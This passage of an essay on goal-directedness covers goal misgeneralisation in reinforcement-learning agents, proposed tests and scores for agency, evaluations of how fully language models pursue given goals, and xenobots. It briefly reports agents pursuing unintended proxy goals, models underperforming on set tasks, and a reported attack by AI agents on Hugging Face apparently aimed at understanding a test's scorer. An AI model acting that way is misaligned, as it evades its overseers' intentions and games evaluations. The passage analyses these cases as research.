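|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Went to the end |
| Coin moved | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Usually went to the end |
| Passable end wall | Not tested | Stays at the wall | Goes through | Went through |

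The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, but the critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on it. The agent's two parts therefore seem to have learned different substitutes for the coin. Anyone who located the agent's goal in its value estimate, much as Powers located a goal in a reference signal, would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

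It is also debatable whether "moving right" is a goal at all, because it has no final condition. It resembles the heading that a dung beetle keeps by using the Milky Way. But it is more than a fixed movement, because to keep going, the agent gets around obstacles it has never met.

Other games gave similar results. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. They rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training, chests were twice as common as keys. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying.

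The agent's trainers had rewarded it only for opening chests, but while keys were scarce, collecting them helped it open more chests. The agent seems to have turned a means into an end. Similarly, if a person goes on saving money long after he has enough for any conceivable use, we would ordinarily say that saving has become one of his goals.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents trained to seek objects with particular features, such as being red or cross-shaped. Some agents trained in one stage and others in two, with a different object in each stage. Agents that met more features in training pursued more goals afterwards. When the two objects shared a feature, the order in which an agent learned to seek them also affected what it later pursued. Two agents rewarded for all the same things can therefore have different goals, so a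 list of everything that earned an agent reward is not enough to identify its goals.

### What did the training select?

Training, like natural selection, keeps behaviour because of its results, so it might give an agent selected effects. The likeness is fairly close, because tendencies that bring reward grow at the expense of others, whereas the split in Boorse's hose had no competitors. But training usually alters a single network repeatedly, without a population of agents that leave offspring. A definition that requires copies of earlier things therefore fits training only loosely.

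If training does supply selected effects, the selected effect in CoinRun is presumably getting the coin. The character always had to run right to get it, but only the coin brought the reward. Without the coins, running right would have earned nothing, and training would not have strengthened it. On this account, an agent that runs past a coin fails to do what its behaviour is for, like a heart that can't pump.

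Dretske's account of structuring causes seems to give the same answer. The network responds to pictures by moving right because moving right brought coins, just as the rat presses its lever because pressing brought food. But Dretske also required that the rat's inner state cause the pressing because of what that state indicated. An agent that ignores coins is unlikely to be acting on a state that indicates where the coin is. Training more likely connected its movements to states that indicate obstacles and open ground.

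When the rat that had learned to turn right in Tolman's maze missed the food, we still thought it was after food, because it was hungry and would have eaten the food if it had come across it. The CoinRun agent runs past coins it comes across, which is a good reason to deny that it is trying to get the coin and is mistaken about where the coin is.

Langosco and colleagues compare such agents with human beings. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. A couple who use contraception are not failing at something they were trying to do. Similarly, the agent's behaviour may be *for* getting coins, in the selected-effect sense, without the agent pursuing coins.

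In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin uses Dretske's account to distinguish supervised learning from reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, trainers show a program an example, such as a photograph, and correct its answer. Butlin argues that programs trained either way meet Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But he holds that only those trained by reinforcement learning are agents. Labelling one photograph "cat" has no effect on which photograph comes next, while a jump in CoinRun changes what the character faces a moment later. Reinforcement learning takes such effects into account, so it produces systems that use the effects of one output to do better with later ones.

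This does capture an important part of purpose, doing one thing in order to be able to do another, but copies pose a problem. Engineers can record a trained agent's moves and use supervised learning to make a second network imitate them. If the imitation is perfect, both networks jump at the same pits and run past the same coins, but only the original has learned from the results of its own moves. A defender could reasonably reply that the copy inherits its functions from the original, but that makes it harder to claim that the training method makes a system an agent.

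### If actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is, roughly, an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change its size if the pipe were wider, so it would not count as an agent. This test doesn't begin with a list of possible goals.

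Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can set off left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on the ice and goes the opposite way. The cheese has a 90 per cent chance of being on the right. If the mouse sets off to the right, it has a 70 per cent chance of getting the cheese, because it succeeds if the cheese is on the right and it doesn't slip (0.75 × 0.9) or if the cheese is on the left and it does (0.25 × 0.1).

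| Chance of slipping | Chance the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after setting off left | Chance of cheese after setting off right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

If the experimenters move the cheese or make the ice much more slippery, and the mouse has a chance to learn about the change, a mouse that wants cheese will start setting off to the left, but one that merely likes the right-hand side will not.

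A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Likewise, they argue that a finished reinforcement learning policy generally fails because it no longer changes, but the training process passes because it would have produced a different policy in a different game.

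By this test, the training process in CoinRun is unexpectedly an agent, and it adapts to the coin. The finished player, which runs past coins, is not an agent. The homeostat has a better claim to being one than the player does, because its switches found new settings after Ashby reversed a connection.

The test takes up Perry's proposal that purposive behaviour must be open to modification, and it has the same drawback. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls eggs out of the nest, but if rolling stops working, the chick may be no better at adapting than a policy that has finished training. We would then have to say that only the chick and its evolutionary history together make an agent. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of result, and think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

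How many goals a system has depends partly on how finely we divide it. The test identifies two agents in a system with an actor and a critic. The critic adapts its predictions to match the reward, while the actor adapts only to the critic's output. If we describe the same system more coarsely, leaving out the critic, it is one agent that seeks reward. An engineer who described the system in detail but forgot to count the actor as an agent would make the serious mistake of concluding that nothing in it was trying to influence the reward.

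### A score for the intentional stance

Dennett said that we may treat something as having goals when doing so helps us predict it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a numerical measure based on this idea. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

In their simplest case, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see it. They assign a utility of 1 to reaching the cheese and −1 to missing it. The model then predicts that the mouse will move towards the cheese with probability *e*<sup>β</sup>/(*e*<sup>β</sup> + *e*<sup>−β</sup>), where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. A β of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a β of about 0.69 gives 80 per cent. They choose the β that best fits the mouse's behaviour. They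 then average the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the same average for random guessing.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Average for the best model | Average for guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

The mouse in the last row always runs away from the cheese. It gets the same score as one that always runs to it because it is equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such scores could be made negative. The measure also handles Dennett's lectern, which scores zero because it can do only one thing, so no supposed goal can improve on guessing.

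The researchers tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. An agent that made more random moves got a lower score, as it should. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the score for the real target fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when they had the computer search for the goal that best predicted the agent's moves, the score stayed high. The best agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal of only those squares predicted its moves better than the goal it was rewarded for reaching.

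MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on which outcomes we think of measuring. If we count an agent's own movements as possible goals, any agent that never acts at random gets the highest score for making exactly the movements it makes. The measure also covers only the situations in which we have watched the agent. In CoinRun's training levels, getting the coin and reaching the end would predict the agent's behavior about equally well, and watching it longer there would not distinguish the two goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining how a network works inside might help.

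### Language models that stop measuring

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* calls reinforcement learning the basis for agency in artificial systems. Investigators now cite motives to explain what such agents do. In August 2026, for example, the evaluation organisation METR reported that an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face seemed mainly motivated by understanding how a test's scorer worked.

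Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can receive its goal in words. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their abilities to achieve the goal they have been given. A model may fail because it can't do a task or because it doesn't try very hard, and only the second counts against its goal-directedness. They define the score as

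(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 centimetres, and the model would average 18 if it fully used its abilities. If its towers actually average 17, its score is two thirds, because it gains two of the possible three centimetres over random choice.

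The blocks were imaginary and between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. To measure a model's ability, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how good its towers would be if it estimated heights equally well while building. Other tasks involved splitting the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with interruptions from random moves and passages from Wikipedia.

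Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then went on without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

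The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them. But a low score may not mean that a model lacks direction. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring might be pursuing brevity instead. The score measures how strongly a model pursues the goal we give it, but doesn't show what else it may be pursuing.

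### Looking for the goal inside

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both behaviour and inner workings. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When they removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key.

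Nobody had asked the model to collect keys. The researchers guess that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. The model behaved a little like the agent that hoarded keys, except that its tendency to seek them probably came from text about games.

They then trained a second, simpler network to read the layout of the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. The resulting maps were blurred, but on average they placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers call them cognitive maps, a term from Tolman's tradition. The maps let them ask Bennett's question about what an animal registers. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the model's own map. Those moves seem to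 reflect an inaccurate map more than a lack of direction.

The model may not be steering by the decoded map. If it were, its moves should fit that map better than the real grid, but they fitted the map 82.5 per cent of the time and the real grid about 87 per cent. The researchers reply that the decoding forces a blurred position into a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the moves fitted the map better than the grid. But allowing more squares also makes any move more likely to count as right.

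The second reason is that a network can contain information without using it. A ship's log records the ship's position, but tearing out a page doesn't change the course. When the researchers altered the model's activity in a single layer at the places they had been reading, its moves did not change. They could change its moves only by intervening in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They acknowledge they have not yet shown that the map guides the model.

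### Degrees of agency

Butlin has also argued that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks those that search ahead using a model of their surroundings may also reasonably count as acting for reasons. A chess program that rejects a move because its search finds a strong reply would qualify, but the CoinRun agent would not, since it goes straight from the picture to the action.

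*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the stricter view that the essential property of any agent, natural or artificial, is the ability to model the outcomes of its possible actions. By that standard, the CoinRun agent is not an agent, and many simple animals may not be either.

The philosopher Leonard Dung holds that artificial agency comes in degrees along several dimensions, including goal-directedness, long-term planning and acting for reasons, with no single threshold. The CoinRun agent could then rank quite high on one dimension and at the bottom of another. This describes the machines better than a yes or no does. It leaves open how to combine the dimensions, but for most purposes that may not be necessary.

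Some researchers have started to score such dimensions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores a system's purpose by how well it keeps to a goal. A system with no representation of a goal gets 0, one that can restate its goal but is easily diverted gets 1, and one that keeps to it for a short while gets 2. The test suits systems that can state their goals, but it is harder to apply to Pask's taciturn systems. The CoinRun agent, for example, keeps very firmly to its direction but can't restate anything.

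In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger rejects the comparison between organisms and algorithms, arguing that their architectures are radically different. Natural agency, he says, requires a "hierarchical circularity" that algorithms lack, however large or sophisticated they become. He therefore argues that we should avoid the term "AI agent" and call the field "algorithmic mimicry". Like the theorists of self-maintenance, he judges agency by how a system is organised, not only by how it pursues a target.

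Jaeger has a point about the CoinRun agent, which has nothing at stake. When the character dies, the level restarts and the program is unharmed. But "mimicry" suggests copying, and nobody trained this agent to imitate a creature that wanted to go right. Its direction came from its own history of reward, against its trainers' intentions, and we need to know that direction to predict what the agent will do. So the objection counts more against saying that the agent cares where it ends up than against saying that it has a direction of its own. The objection also applies only to algorithms, and leaves open what we should say about a machine made of living cells.

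## Machines built from frog cells: the boundary approached from biology

The cyberneticists expected engineers to build with living material one day. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote in 1943 that anyone designing an animal-like robot would for the moment use metal and vacuum tubes, but that later engineers, knowing more about proteins, might copy an animal's structure as well as its behaviour. They added that "the ultimate model of a cat is of course another cat", whether born of a cat or synthesised in a laboratory.

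Suppose someone synthesised a cat to keep mice out of a barn. It would wait at mouse holes like any other cat, and by the 1943 definitions it would be just as purposeful. But like a torpedo, it would also have a maker who wanted something from it. Nobody can synthesise a cat, but since 2020 researchers have been building much simpler things out of frog cells.

### From a simulation to a dish

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, used a computer to generate the shapes. The building blocks were of two kinds, a passive one that stood for skin and a contracting one that stood for heart muscle, and the target was to travel as far as possible in ten seconds. An *evolutionary algorithm* began with random arrangements of blocks, simulated how far each one moved, deleted the poor designs and replaced them with randomly altered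 copies of the better ones. The researchers ran this process a hundred times from different starting populations.

The first designs bounded across simulated dry land and spent nearly half of each stride in the air. Real tissue could not do this, because it sinks and keeps part of its underside on the floor of the dish. The researchers therefore simulated the designs under water and gave their muscle blocks random timing. They then scrambled the timing further, kept the designs that still moved, and rejected any that were more than half muscle. They also rejected designs with very narrow gaps, because living tissue tends to close gaps under about a tenth of a millimetre.

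To build the chosen design, the researchers took tissue from early embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. They laid future heart muscle between two layers of future skin, let the layers heal together, and carved the result with forceps and a fine hot wire. As the heart cells beat, the body pushed against the dish and crept on what IEEE EMBS describes as twitching "legs". It could live for days or weeks without food. Most people call these organisms *xenobots*, but the researchers' formal name is "reconfigurable organisms", which *Biological Robots*, a 2023 article on the field, explains as a reference to robots built from modules.

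The researchers built six xenobots to the same design and recorded 27 ten-minute runs. The xenobots moved in the direction the simulation had predicted. When the researchers turned them upside down, the xenobots travelled much less far, as the simulation had also predicted. This is good evidence that the design produced the movement, since the same muscle was beating in both positions.

The crawling is not much evidence of purpose, because nothing in the experiment suggests that a xenobot detected where it was going or corrected its course. Covering distance was the researchers' goal, and they had put it into the algorithm, not the tissue. By the 1943 classification, a xenobot is more like a clock than a target-seeking torpedo, because its crawling is active but not teleological.

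But xenobots did correct damage by closing up when cut, although nobody had selected designs for healing. In Pask's terms, the goal *for* the xenobot was distance, while the goal *in* it had more to do with staying in one piece. The two goals could conflict, because the tissue would have closed a narrow gap even if the design needed it.

### Gathering loose cells

Future skin cells from a frog, left together in salt water, form a swimming ball without a designer's help. The ball is covered in cilia, tiny beating hairs that make it swim in a corkscrew. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) put twelve such balls, each of about 3,000 cells, into a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. A pile of at least 50 cells could stick together and, over five days, grow cilia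 and begin to swim. The researchers then moved the largest of these offspring to a fresh dish of loose cells, where they could make piles of their own.

Dishes of loose cells without any swimmers produced no offspring. Even with swimmers, the offspring became fewer and smaller with each generation, until they were too small to swim. The researchers therefore used an evolutionary algorithm to look for parent shapes that would keep the process going longer. The best shape they could build was a C with a narrow mouth, like Pac-Man. "Why one tiny mouth? Why not five?" Kriegman asks in the Wyss Institute's *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*, adding that no human engineer would have come up with this shape.

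| Shape of the first parents | Trials | Generations of offspring in each trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| C | 3 | 2, 3, 4 |

There were only eight trials, and a fungal infection cut short the least successful run with C-shapes. Still, the parents' shape probably explains the difference better than the supply of cells does, because balls made offspring of about the same size even when the researchers tripled the density of loose cells. C-shaped parents made bigger offspring, and bigger offspring produced more generations. But those offspring were balls, so they did not inherit the useful shape.

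The term "self-replication" makes this sound more purposeful than it was. In earlier experiments, similar swimmers had pushed artificial particles into piles as a side effect of moving about. A decoy can fool a torpedo because the torpedo steers by noise, but as far as these experiments show, loose cells did not guide the swimmers, so a decoy would have had nothing to imitate.

In 2023 Gizem Gumuskaya, Michael Levin and colleagues described similar swimmers, called "anthrobots", which grow from single cells of an adult human windpipe without any carving. Where a clump of anthrobots bridged a scratch in a sheet of human nerve cells, the nerve cells grew back beneath it. Nobody had designed the anthrobots to do this, and it would be hasty to say that they were trying to.

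### Whose purpose?

If a xenobot's purposes are its designers' purposes, two xenobots can do much the same thing while only one does it for a purpose. On this view, a xenobot is a machine with the same kind of extrinsic purpose as a knife. The 2020 xenobots are for covering distance, and the C-shapes are for producing many generations, because the researchers chose those targets. But nobody designed the plain balls to multiply, so a C-shape gathers cells for a purpose and a ball does not.

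The selected-effects account of function gives a different result. Heart muscle spread among the frog's ancestors because it pumped blood, so that is its function even when it moves a xenobot. No xenobot is descended from successful crawlers, and C-shaped xenobots don't produce C-shaped offspring, so neither crawling nor gathering cells is a selected effect. Closing a wound is a selected effect, because animals whose skin healed left more offspring than those whose skin didn't. On this account, a xenobot is a displaced piece of frog whose only biological functions are the ones its cells already had.

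*There’s Plenty of Room Right Here*, a 2023 paper on living things as machines, gives the frog's evolutionary past a larger role. According to the paper, evolution produced cells that live flat on the frog's skin when other cells force them to, but assemble into a creature that explores when left on their own. This is a fair description of what the cells do, but natural selection can hardly have favoured the second ability for its own sake, because no frog had more offspring as a result of its loose skin cells being able to swim around a dish. The ability is more likely a by-product of others, just as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping blood.

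If purpose comes from self-maintenance, a xenobot's activities have a purpose only if they help keep it going. Its cells renew their parts as other cells do, and closing a wound holds them together. But swimming brings in no food, since a xenobot lives on energy left over from the egg, and making offspring does nothing for the parents. A xenobot would therefore be a very simple organism with purposes of its own, but these would not include swimming or reproducing, the abilities that made it famous.

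| Activity | Did the designers aim at it? | Did past selection favour it? | Does it help to maintain the xenobot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling on heart muscle | Yes | No | No |
| Closing a cut | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gathering loose cells (balls) | No | No | No |
| Gathering loose cells (C-shapes) | Yes | No | No |

We can use more than one column at once. Jonas was right that serving a purpose differs from having one, but the same creature can do both. A dairy cow produces milk for the farmer and eats grass to feed herself, and nobody thinks she must be classed as only equipment or only an animal.

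### An outdated idea of a machine

*Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (Levin and Watson, 2025) traces the long dispute over whether organisms are machines to a seeming mismatch between the molecules in a cell, which biologists usually describe as machinery, and the creatures those molecules make up, which build themselves and pursue goals.

The biologist Levin and the roboticist Joshua Bongard both worked on the xenobots. In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, Bongard and Levin (2021) argue that people who contrast organisms with machines are usually thinking of old machines, which people designed, which behave predictably, and which anyone can understand by taking them apart. But engineers now evolve robots and parts of jet engines with algorithms like the one that proposed the xenobots. Some printers can make almost all their own parts. Knowing the strength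 of one connection in a neural network tells us very little about what the whole network will do. Levin complains in Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* that many of his opponents never specify which machines they mean.

Bongard and Levin accept that organisms still mostly differ from machines in pursuing goals at several levels at once. Tadpoles swim together in a circle that keeps nutrients flowing past their gills, while each tadpole competes with the rest. Within each tadpole, the parts of the face move towards the arrangement of a frog's face, even if they start in the wrong places, and single cells keep their chemistry steady. The parts of today's machines rarely have their own goals, but Bongard and Levin expect engineers to soon build machines whose parts do.

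This is a good reply to anyone who thinks of machines as clockwork, but some differences between machines and organisms remain. The philosopher Daniel Nicholson, one of their opponents, had said that one mark of a machine is that we can stop it, take it apart, repair it and put it back together. They answer that modern machines are hard to understand in this way. That is true, but an engineer can still stop a neural network, copy it and restart it a year later with nothing lost. Nobody can do that with a frog, although a frozen bacterium comes close.

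Their own definition has a different problem. They define a machine, roughly, as any system that extends an agent's power to change the world, provided that design or evolution produced it and something can control it. Domesticated animals such as sheepdogs therefore count as machines. Because this definition relies on the idea of an agent, we can't then explain agents by calling them machines. Canguilhem had given much the same warning about explaining life by its products.

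### How much persuasion does it take?

Bongard and Levin propose replacing the division between machines and agents with a scale of *persuadability*, which ranks systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. To change what a mechanical clock does, we have to alter its parts, but we can train a dog with rewards and give a person a reason. We have to push a 200-kilogram block of aluminium to move it, but a robot of the same weight may need only a signal, because it does the rest of the work itself.

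Levin developed the idea in "Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere" (2022). He treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree and thinks experiments should determine the degree. We try rewiring a system, resetting its goal, training it or reasoning with it, and see which gives the best prediction and control. This is close to Dennett's test for the intentional stance, but it puts more weight on intervening than on observing.

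The best example in Bongard and Levin's paper is a flatworm, which can regrow missing parts. They describe a pattern of voltages across the worm's cells that guides what it will regrow after an injury and does not reflect its present anatomy. When researchers altered the pattern, the worms grew two heads, and did so again in later regenerations even though their genes were normal. The voltages seem to work like the reference signal in Powers's theory, since the researchers changed only the goal state and the worm's cells then reached it.

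This is good evidence that tissue can have a goal in Pask's sense, and the experiment could have failed. It does not show that having one head or two matters to the tissue, any more than 20 degrees matters to a thermostat.

Bongard and Levin suggest measuring persuadability by comparing the effort we put in with the change we get out. But a small effort can produce a large change without persuasion, as when a shout starts an avalanche. The robot differs from the avalanche because it would still reach the right place if we put a chair in its way, so the measure also has to include plasticity. Nor does low persuadability show that a creature has few goals. A cat is harder to train than a dog, but we don't conclude that it has fewer goals, since creatures sometimes resist persuasion because they want something else.

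A single xenobot can have two positions on the scale. To change how it crawled, the researchers had to turn it over or build a different one, as they would with a clock, but it closed wounds without their help. Bongard and Levin allow for this, since they hold that a system's cells and the whole system can have different degrees of autonomy.

### The motor car that burns its own brakes

Nicholson thinks we would gain nothing by stretching the word "machine". He agrees that machines are purposive, but holds that their purposes are extrinsic while those of organisms are intrinsic, because an organism's activity serves to maintain its own organisation. In *Reconceptualizing the Organism* (2018), he adds an argument from thermodynamics. Usable energy tends to run down, so an organism stays organised only by continually taking in more of it and giving off heat and waste, whereas a machine can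 stay intact while idle.

He considers the objection that a running engine also takes in fuel and gives off waste. Extending Jonas's point about petrol, he replies that we can always distinguish an engine's fixed frame from the material flowing through it, but an organism's frame is itself part of that flow.

Nicholson also denies that servomechanisms bridge the gap. He argues that the cyberneticists dropped part of the meaning of Cannon's word "homeostasis". Cannon had introduced it for the steady states of a body that constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings, but they applied it to any device that corrects itself. Nicholson adds that the range of a servomechanism's corrections is fixed in advance. The homeostat coped with a glass fibre that Ashby had not planned for, but it did so by searching settings he had built in.

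Nicholson's best argument against stretching the word "machine" comes from a 1954 paper by Kapp, which compared the living body to a car whose chassis, brakes and pistons all contained fuel. Some of this fuel burned whenever the driver pressed the accelerator. Nicholson asks what such a car could teach us about bodies, since it works like no real car. If we redefine "machine" every time an organism does something that machines don't, then "organisms are machines" becomes true but uninformative.

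But a xenobot is a fairly good match for Kapp's car. Its skin and muscle cells carry its fuel, which it uses up as it moves, and its designers planned its shape on a computer. Nicholson could answer that it is an organism that people have trimmed, like a bonsai tree. Bongard and Levin would call it a machine, and the two sides could still disagree about this even if they agreed about everything that happens in the dish.

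### Two kinds of analogy

In "The Machine-Organism Relation Revisited" (2023), Maurizio Esposito and Lorenzo Baravalle trace such disputes to the definition of "machine", on which people have never agreed. Each definition tends to reflect the technology of its time, so whether organisms are like machines in general depends mostly on which definition we choose. Esposito and Baravalle recommend drawing analogies between particular relations instead, in the form "A is to B as C is to D".

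For example, we might say that the methyl tags on a bacterium's receptors regulate its tumbling as an integral controller regulates a car's speed. This analogy has testable consequences, and experiments by Alon and his colleagues confirmed one of them without anyone having to decide whether a bacterium is a machine.

Particular analogies can succeed or fail, and the failures are informative. Physiologists could check Wiener's comparison of purpose tremor with hunting in a ship's steering gear, and his opponents could have accepted it without conceding that a patient resembled a ship in any other way.

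Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature to which the room returns. Carving a xenobot might similarly change the shape to which its tissue returns. Kriegman and colleagues report that carved xenobots keep their shape and close their cuts, but a cut might close whether or not the tissue had stored the new shape as a goal. A more revealing test would be to cut one arm off a C-shaped xenobot and see whether the tissue regrows the arm, only seals the wound, or rounds into a ball.
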